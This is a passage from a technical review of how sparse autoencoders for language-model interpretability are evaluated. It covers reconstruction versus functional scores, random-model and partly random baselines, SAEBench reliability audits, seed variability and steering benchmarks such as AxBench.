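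Another reason the scores agreed is that the SAEs differed in dictionary size. More latents can improve reconstruction and probing separately, so better reconstruction need not cause better probing, or predict it among SAEs of equal size. When Gao and colleagues varied L0 instead, the scores diverged. A higher L0 improves reconstruction, but it made token-pattern explanations worse. Probing first improved and then declined. Ablation effects became narrower at first, but the trend reversed at an L0 of 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

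Gao and colleagues found some agreement between structural and functional scores when comparing architectures. TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs and generally had better probing scores. Token-pattern explanations of their latents also had more than 1.5 times the recall, with only slightly lower precision. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs also scored worse than newer architectures on most metrics. Neither result shows that a small lead in reconstruction among the newer architectures predicts better functional scores.

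### The same error can hide different losses

Reconstruction error measures how much of the activation is missing, but not which part. Suppose every activation is two numbers, each either 1 or −1. The first gives the sentiment of a text and the second its language. One SAE reproduces the first number and sets the second to zero, and another does the reverse. Both need one active latent per token and have a squared error of 1. A probe on the first SAE's reconstructions could read sentiment perfectly but only guess the language, while a probe on the second's could read the language perfectly but only guess the sentiment.

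Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of this. The "decoders" in the title are linear probes, which are unrelated to the SAE's own decoder. Let $X$ be a table of $n$ activations, one per row, and $y$ a list of values to predict from them, such as sentiment scores. A probe with a penalty $\mu$ on large weights makes the predictions $K_X\,y$, where

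$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\mu I)^{-1}X^\top$$

A second probe, fitted to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$, predicts $K_{\hat{X}}\,y$. The squared difference between the two sets of predictions measures how much the SAE has changed what a probe can read about $y$:

$$d(y) = \lVert K_X\,y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\rVert_2^2$$

For any value of $\mu$, Deshpande constructs two reconstructions with the same L0, the same squared error and the same average of $d$ over all possible targets. But each does better than the other on some targets.

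Squared error also gives high-variance directions much more weight than a probe needs. Deshpande compares the effects of leaving out one direction in a simplified setting, where the reconstruction can use a limited number of directions but does not have to be sparse. If $s$ is the direction's total squared size over the $n$ activations, leaving it out adds $s$ to the squared error, but only $\left(\frac{s}{s+n\mu}\right)^2$ to the disagreement between probes. With $n\mu = 1$, leaving out a direction with $s = 100$ adds 25 times as much squared error as leaving out one with $s = 4$, but only about 1.5 times as much probe disagreement. Training an SAE on squared error therefore strongly favors using latents for the larger direction, even if a researcher could read both almost equally well from the original activations.

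Deshpande then added the disagreement between probes to the training loss of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, and compared three of these SAEs each with an ordinary SAE that had the same starting weights and training data. The added term lowered the disagreement by 10.6–11.4%, while reconstruction error changed by less than a third of a percent and L0 by less than one latent. So two SAEs that look the same on a sparsity-fidelity plot can differ measurably in what a probe can recover.

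Compared with ordinary SAEs, the new ones did slightly less harm to GPT-2 small's predictions on general text, but they made the model 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at naming the person who receives something. In a separate pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the new method. Preserving information in the reconstruction evidently doesn't concentrate a concept in a few latents. The evidence comes mostly from one layer of a small model, and the probes in the main test predicted random targets instead of concepts.

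SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly can still have very different latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them with zero error, and the active decoder directions of one can be almost perpendicular to those of another.

For example, suppose two decoder directions lie at 80° to $v$, on opposite sides of it. If both latents fire equally, their components perpendicular to $v$ cancel and the sum points along $v$. Another SAE can do the same with perpendicular components in a different dimension. The reconstruction of an activation along $v$ is perfect, but deleting one latent leaves an error almost three times as long as the activation, while deleting both leaves an error only as long as the activation. A test that ablates single latents would therefore be very misleading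 for this SAE. Favoring sparsity more strongly would rule out the pair, because one latent along $v$ is enough, but a TopK SAE with k = 2 gains nothing from leaving the second latent unused.

### How the wrong L0 produces wrong latents

In these examples, structural scores fail to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe a worse problem, in which the SAE with the correct latents has the higher reconstruction error.

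One experiment used artificial activations generated from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, so the correct L0 was 11. An SAE trained at that L0 recovered the features exactly. The experiment then compared two SAEs with an L0 of 5, one trained and the other built from the true features. The trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73, compared with 4.88), although its latents mixed several features together. A researcher who judged the two by plotting reconstruction against L0 would therefore reject the correct SAE.

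A smaller example shows why mixing helps. Suppose two perpendicular features are sometimes active together, each at strength 1, but the SAE can use only one latent per token. If each feature has its own pure latent, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, for a squared error of 1. Now tilt each latent's direction 10° towards the other feature. The error on tokens with both features falls to about 0.66, while the error on tokens with a single feature rises from 0 to only 0.03. The tilt lowers the total error even if single-feature tokens are ten times as common. For a very small tilt, the error on tokens with both features falls in proportion to the angle, while the error on single-feature tokens rises only in proportion to its square, so some tilt always lowers the total error.

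Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training pushes an SAE away from the correct latents even if it starts with them. They saw this in a toy model with five features and a correct L0 of 2. They started an SAE with the correct latents but an L0 of 1.8. When one feature tended to occur with the others, the SAE mixed some of it into the latents for the others, and when it tended to occur without them, the SAE mixed in a negative amount. They suggest that in a real model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component for Harry Potter.

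Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many of the other latents were still correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Raising a too-low L0 later in training did not fully repair the damage, but lowering a too-high L0 let the SAE find the correct features.

Another structural metric detected the problem better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the correct L0, because at the wrong L0 latents mix in the same features and become more similar to each other. Averaging over all pairs is a poor way to find a few duplicates, but it can detect mixing that affects most of the dictionary. They report that on Gemma 2 2B, the L0 indicated by this metric coincides with the best sparse probing results. Here a structural score did predict a functional one, though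 it measured the dictionary rather than the reconstruction.

They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The warning is reasonable, but the toy models have a known number of active features, and it is not clear that a real language model has a single correct L0. The SAEBench results don't point to one value either. Automated interpretability scores are best at a low L0, SCR scores at a moderate one and TPP scores at one above 400, although biases in the tests could explain some of the disagreement.

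### What recent releases report

According to Karvonen and colleagues, results on interpretability are often secondary or inconclusive in the papers that introduce new architectures.

Evaluations of public SAE collections also tend to emphasize reconstruction. He et al. (2026) evaluate the reconstruction of their Qwen3 SAEs with explained variance and the increase in the model's loss, then present a case study steering the model towards refusing requests. Some of their larger SAEs for attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less reliably than smaller ones at the same L0. He et al. suggest feature splitting and absorption as possible causes, but reconstruction metrics can't confirm this.

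McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built *Gemma Scope 2* for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They justify choosing JumpReLU partly on the grounds that it is a "slight Pareto improvement" over other approaches on the sparsity-fidelity frontier. But they also use Matryoshka training and penalise latents that fire too often. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts. A team that cared only about reconstruction at a given L0 would have had little reason to use Matryoshka training, given its results in SAEBench.

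The release includes SAEs with target L0 values of 10 and 100 at every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 at four layers of each model. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that low L0 leads to mixed latents, the SAEs with a target L0 of 10 are the most likely to have them, even if they reconstruct well for their sparsity.

### Is good reconstruction necessary?

Good reconstruction at a low L0 is not sufficient for good functional scores. The dictionary with one latent per data point proves this in principle, and the Matryoshka and *C²R* results show that it matters for SAEs people train.

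The evidence that good reconstruction is necessary is much weaker. Karvonen and colleagues hold this view, but they did not design SAEBench to test it. The best support comes from ReLU SAEs, which reconstruct worst and also do badly on most functional tests. But they differ from the other architectures in more than reconstruction, so poor reconstruction may not be the cause. A direct test would be to make reconstruction gradually worse in otherwise similar SAEs and record when each functional score begins to fall.

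Some functional scores can be good even when reconstruction is poor. *C²R* reports that removing either of two restrictions on which pairs of latents its penalty affects reduced absorption but made reconstruction significantly worse. In principle, a dictionary of 35 latents, each a perfect detector for one of SAEBench's labelled concepts, would get a perfect score on sparse probing while leaving out nearly everything else in the activation.

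Reconstruction matters little to a researcher who only wants a latent that detects toxicity, but a great deal to one who claims that the latents account for the whole activation, or who edits a code and returns the decoded result to the model, as in RAVEL. SCR and TPP are less sensitive to reconstruction quality because SAEBench adds the reconstruction error back after deleting latents.

If an SAE reconstructs activations much less accurately than other SAEs at the same L0, that is a good reason to suspect a problem, provided that the L0 is not too low. Nobody has established how good reconstruction has to be for each use, and among SAEs that reconstruct reasonably well, a small difference in reconstruction is very weak evidence of which has the better latents.

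## Do functional scores measure what they claim to?

A high functional score is evidence of a good SAE only if a bad SAE would score lower. To check this, researchers build SAEs that should score poorly. One way is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Another is to keep the trained language model and fix part of the SAE at random values.

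If SAEs for a random language model score as well as SAEs for a trained one, a high score isn't evidence that the latents reflect anything the model learned. Nor is it evidence that training the SAE achieved much if a partly random SAE scores as well as a fully trained one on the same model.

### Ordinary SAEs on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

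- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so the word "papers" never looks the same twice.

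Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated interpretability could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

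A random model can produce interpretable latents because text is already sparse. Most words are absent from any given passage, and each word has its own vector. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sum of the same few features in new directions, and an SAE can look for those directions as well as for the old ones. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this structure and some that they increase it, but they leave open which effect explains the language-model results.

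The latents from random models are mostly simple. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and calculated the share $q_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the randomised models. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "papers" and another on "trainers". Such latents score well because a judge can easily predict when they fire, but they indicate only which token is present.

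High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, because the control had high entropy and its latents made no sense. The trained models differed in having latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Averaging the interpretability scores hides this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that an average interpretability score can't show that SAEs find anything language models learn, but not that SAEs fail to do so.

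Other functional metrics do better on this control. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained language model scored higher than the random one on most metrics, though not on targeted probe perturbation (TPP). In their board-game experiments, coverage of chess positions was also far lower for a random model. Heap and colleagues argue that board games are a special case, because rare words correspond to meanings in a way that chess concepts need not. Another, simpler reason may be that the chess test uses concepts the researchers chose in advance, whereas any pattern that a judge can describe can score well on automated interpretability, and single-token patterns are the easiest to describe.

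### Partly random SAEs on a trained language model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. For each ordinary SAE, they trained three restricted versions on the same data. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values. The second fixes the encoder templates at random values, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The third lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.

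The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

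In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the baseline with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The one with a fixed decoder came closest on probing but was far behind on RAVEL, while the one with a nearly random decoder equaled the trained SAE on RAVEL but fell behind on probing. Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but their summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric.

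The trained SAEs also did better in the statistical tests than the word "match" implies. In 30 comparisons across two architectures and three layers of two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at RAVEL in 20. The remaining third of the comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good, because each side had only three seeds.

Some of the RAVEL comparisons could hardly have shown a difference between the fully trained SAEs and the baselines, because the trained SAEs did little better than a trivial edit, which scores about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B.

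The scores also depend on which half of the SAE is random. Automated interpretability and sparse probing use only when and how strongly latents fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good scores on these two tests are less surprising than they seem. Randomizing the encoder is the stricter control, and the resulting SAE did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on automated interpretability.

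Even so, the random encoder's probing score is uncomfortably high. Guessing gives 0.50, so the random encoder achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept direction, but the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. Sparse probing picks the best latent for each concept, so it benefits from having many to choose from. SAEBench's baseline of raw activation channels scored 0.65 at the same layer, about the same as the random encoder.

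The nearly random decoder can still align partly with features, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is 30 times the typical cosine between random directions. In the absorption example, a decoder direction with a cosine of 0.12 was enough to carry the information that "short" begins with S.

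Tightening the limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95 means a decoder direction can have a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Under this limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68, and one-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.64. RAVEL dropped by only 0.05 under a much stricter limit, so learned directions contribute less to that score than a researcher would hope.

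For each labelled property of an image, such as a bird's striped belly, Klotz and colleagues look for a small group of latents that can predict it, counting the property as present when at least one of them fires. The matching score is the F1 score of that prediction. Larger dictionaries improve it even without training, for the same reason that they help sparse probing, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

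Their other score, TAPAScore, uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one property. If a plain belly is changed to a striped one, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. A group of latents scores +1 if it goes from silent to active, −1 if it goes from active to silent and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over many pairs shows whether the latents respond to the property itself or to something that usually accompanies it.

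Klotz and colleagues report that these two scores were the only metrics they evaluated that reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. They designed both scores, so an independent check would be useful. They also worked with image models, where it is easier than in text to change one property without changing others. Larger dictionaries tended to score higher on matching the labels but lower on responding reliably to the altered images, which again suggests that part of the gain on a matching test comes from having more latents to choose from.

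### Does the same SAE score the same twice?

Most researchers use functional scores to choose between two reasonable SAEs, which takes much more precision than telling a trained SAE from a random one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations for this use. They are TPP, spurious correlation removal (SCR), automated interpretability, RAVEL, the original sparse probing test and a later version called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its probes more carefully.

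Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, a public one with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and changed only the random seed. Any variation in the score must then come from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, a difference is reliable at the 95% level if it exceeds

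$$\Delta = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
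| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 deletions | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 deletions | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. TPP's percentage is inflated because its average is close to zero, and probing's is reduced because guessing alone gives an accuracy of 0.5. In absolute terms, TPP with 50 deletions is no noisier than SCR with 500. But TPP's noise is still a serious problem, because one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for us to tell them apart from a single run.

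Across runs, RAVEL's cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019, compared with 0.001 for the average of its cause and isolation scores. The isolation score must therefore fall by almost as much as the cause score rises. Different runs probably result in different trade-offs between changing the chosen attribute and preserving the others, so comparing two SAEs on the cause score alone would be a mistake.

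### Do scores improve as an SAE trains?

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tracked scores during training. He trained four SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with k = 50 and k = 100) on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them at 28 points. With 500 deletions, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. With 10 deletions, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At those rates, SCR would fall by about 0.10 and 0.05 over the whole run, more than the noise in the table above.

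Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SCR and TPP scores generally rose during training, mostly early on. The two results are compatible if scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. The difference between them may also come from different SAEs and settings.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad metric. This is usually reasonable, but training doesn't improve every property of an SAE. The sparsity penalty rewards absorption, so a good measure of absorption might well get worse as the SAE learns more specific latents. SCR or TPP could in principle fall because the SAE has become worse at separating concepts, and only a test with known features can rule that out.

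Mean squared error separated the four SAEs more clearly than any functional metric did. This tempts researchers who want clear results to rely on reconstruction, even though clear separation is little evidence that squared error measures interpretability.

The functional metrics were much worse at telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds, and asked how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant. He could confidently distinguish the variants' differences from chance on only seven of 34 metrics and settings. Four of these were reconstruction metrics, and the others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. On several of the rest, including the original one-latent probing test, a different variant scored best with each seed.

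The average rank correlation between metrics also fell from 0.44 for the four very different SAEs to 0.08 for the similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, the original sparse probing test with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with the same test using ten. A small gain on one or two of these scores, from one training run, is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE is better.

### An SAE with known answers

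To check whether a metric tracks quality, one needs SAEs whose quality is known, and Chanin got them from *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 chosen features. The generator works as follows:

1. It draws a random direction $f_i$ for each feature in 768 dimensions and nudges the directions apart.
2. For each artificial token, it decides which features are active. Common features occur on up to 40% of tokens and rare ones on about one in 2,000, and some tend to occur together.
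3. It removes any feature whose parent is inactive. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which "golden retriever" could occur only with "dog", and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" never occur together.
4. It gives each active feature a strength $c_i$ and adds everything up with a constant vector $b$:

$$x = \sum_i c_i f_i + b$$

The SAE receives only $x$. Afterwards, the researcher pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the best total match, and averages the absolute cosines between the paired decoder directions and features. This average, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 if the SAE has found the right directions. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so it can represent at most a quarter of the features, on the reasoning that real SAEs are also too small to capture everything a language model represents.

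Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five architectures and seven levels of L0. He also built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true features and their true values. He then made artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and measured the correlation between each score's ranking of the SAEs and their ranking by MCC, where 1 is complete agreement. A sound metric should show no correlation for features too rare for the SAEs to have learned.

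| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, features the SAE should know (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, features it should not know | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, features it should know (10, 100, 500 deletions) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features it should not know | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, features it should know (10, 100, 500 deletions) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

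Sparse probing tracks SAE quality fairly well, but the correlation drops at 16 latents because the test becomes too easy. Almost every trained SAE scores above 99% accuracy there, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP tracks quality better on features the SAE should not have learned than on those it should have, so something else must be affecting its scores.

With 10 deletions, SCR gives acceptable results for the trained SAEs, but the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions, better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because the test deletes a fixed number of latents. If a perfect SAE has one latent for gender, deleting that latent is enough and any further deletion is useless or harmful, while an SAE that spreads gender over ten latents benefits from all ten deletions. With 500 deletions, a precise SAE also risks losing latents for profession,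 which the classifier is supposed to keep. The same effect could explain why SCR falls as training makes latents more specific, though the audit does not test this explanation.

SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 as Chanin varied the artificial data, so even its best result depends on details that nobody can check in a real language model.

### What the artificial data leave out

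In *SynthSAEBench*, every feature is a single direction, which is the assumption built into SAEs. The data contain no curved features like the weekday loop or temperature curve that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. The directions are also random, so related features are no closer than unrelated ones, apart from the small effect of nudging the directions apart, whereas in a real model the features for commas and full stops might share a component.

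The activations also don't come from a language model. Chanin therefore couldn't test automated interpretability, which needs text to describe, or RAVEL, which needs a model that can answer questions about, for example, Paris. Those two evaluations, of the six in the audit, have not been checked against known features.

*SynthSAEBench* presents its synthetic data as a minimum standard, on the grounds that an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This is a good reason to treat failure as a warning, but success and comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret because they can depend on the structure built into the data. In the benchmark's own tests, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best match between latent firing and feature firing, despite poor explained variance. SAEBench found the same pattern, but most features in *SynthSAEBench*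 belong to hierarchies, which Matryoshka training was designed to handle.

Korznikov and colleagues got a very different ranking from the same data. They measured each true feature's cosine similarity with its closest latent and averaged over features. With k = 20, TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka scored 0.31, the lowest of four architectures. With k = 100, they scored 0.83 and 0.38. Korznikov and colleagues used their own training settings, and their measure lets one latent match several features, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the ranking of architectures is not settled even when every true feature is known.

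The same group also tested simpler artificial data, and the results depended heavily on whether all features were equally common. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three architectures recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all common features. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK showed no such advantage over its own random baselines.

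### Different seeds, different latents

Repeating an evaluation on one SAE doesn't show what would happen if someone retrained it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several architectures. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, although they do worse on most benchmarks.

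Low overlap doesn't prove that the unshared latents are meaningless. If a model had about 440,000 features and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 30% of their latents even though every latent matched a real feature. This is only an illustration, since real SAEs are more likely to learn common features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses.

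The choice of seed also adds noise to the scores. In the table of partly random SAEs, the fully trained SAE's one-latent probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds, about three times the 0.009 that Chanin measured when he repeated the test on a single SAE. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differ, but his smallest reliable difference of 0.035 is probably too low a threshold for comparing two designs with one SAE each.

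Averaging over several seeds fixes this for the SAE design but not for individual latents. Two SAEs could both score 0.84 on automated interpretability yet learn mostly different latents, and the difference would not show up in the average. A researcher making a claim about a particular latent, such as one for deception, would do well to check whether a similar latent appears when the SAE is trained from another seed. This check can still miss errors that recur across seeds. The training loss rewards absorption, so a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short" may well have a similar gap with another seed.

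### SAEBench without SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence against TPP is strong. Its scores were noisy, fell during training and did not track known features, and in SAEBench's own run they were no higher for the trained language model than for the random one. SCR did better with few deletions, but it ranked a perfect SAE in the middle of the SAEs tested, so it can't be used to pick the best one.

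SAEBench's most prominent result was that Matryoshka SAEs led on five of eight metrics despite mediocre reconstruction. Apart from SCR and TPP, the five were absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. RAVEL is precise enough to compare quite different SAEs, although a nearly random decoder matched a trained one on it. The sparse probing lead is less certain because the scores were close and the original probing test is noisy.

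The remaining evidence is mostly the absorption score, which the audit did not cover. *C²R* also found less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, which gives the result some independent support. But *C²R* used the same absorption code, so a flaw in the metric would affect both results. It seems safe to say that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption of first letters, but much less safe to say that they separate concepts better in general.

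Setting aside SCR and TPP weakens the case against larger dictionaries more, because absorption is then the only language-model evidence that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well.

ReLU SAEs still score worst on loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL. The finding that reconstruction doesn't predict functional quality among the better architectures also holds, because Matryoshka SAEs still led on the three remaining metrics. But fewer tests now support that finding, and one of them hasn't been audited.

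## Does a good score predict practical usefulness?

Someone with a particular task needs to know which SAE would do it best, and whether any SAE would do it better than a method that needs less compute. A metric can help them choose between SAEs without showing that any SAE is worth using. Researchers have studied both questions most closely for steering.

### How AxBench scores steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether steering can make Gemma 2 models bring a chosen concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of SAE latents. To steer with an SAE, they changed each activation $x$ to

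$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $m_i$ is its maximum value and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. If the factor is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, the text falls apart. For each concept, they therefore tried 14 factors on five instructions, kept the best one and scored it on five others.

A language model acting as judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($C$), for addressing the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

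$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

A response's overall score in AxBench is the harmonic mean of its marks on three criteria, so it is zero if any mark is zero. A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. Because the marks are whole numbers, every response scores either 0 or at least 1. The SAEs in AxBench averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of their responses got a zero on at least one criterion.

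### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* to test whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering five architectures and six levels of L0 on each of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They took 100 latents from each SAE, measured how well a description of each latent predicts where it fires (automated interpretability), and then steered with the same latents.

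Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Each pair of SAEs counts as 1 if the more interpretable SAE also steers better and −1 if it steers worse, and τ is the average over all pairs. If a share $p$ of the pairs agree and there are no ties, τ is $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$. They found a τ of 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for τ corresponds to agreement on between 58% and 71% of pairs.

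Two thirds of these pairs compare SAEs for different language models, a choice researchers don't normally face. But the average τ within a single model was similar, at 0.33, with values from 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 for Qwen.

The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 | Kendall's τ | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
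| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the value at an L0 of 50 is statistically distinguishable from zero. The apparent reversal at an L0 of 520 may well be due to chance. The SAEs also come from three language models, so some of the trend could reflect differences between the models.

Each SAE's scores are averages over only 100 latents, so noise probably makes the link between interpretability and steering performance look weaker than it is. But going by these scores, a researcher who picked the more interpretable of two SAEs would pick the one that is worse for steering about a third of the time.

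### Choosing latents by what they do

An SAE's average steering score includes many latents that hardly affect the output. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), practitioners usually find latents by checking how their values vary with a behaviour in ordinary text, then intervene on them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest correlations is not the best way to steer. In its experiments, latents whose directions resembled that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so keeping only the top few may miss useful latents when a concept is split across several.

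Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, proposed choosing latents for steering by their effect on the output. They pass a latent's decoder direction straight to the model's output layer and take the highest-scoring tokens. The input score measures whether the latent fires on those tokens, and the output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model produce them. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

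Wang and colleagues tested this selection method and an alternative they devised on their own SAEs. For the alternative, they gave the model the neutral opening "From my experience," amplified one latent, and measured the change in $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying the latent raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is −1.39. They favoured latents that caused large changes in either direction, regardless of the latents' descriptions.

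| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

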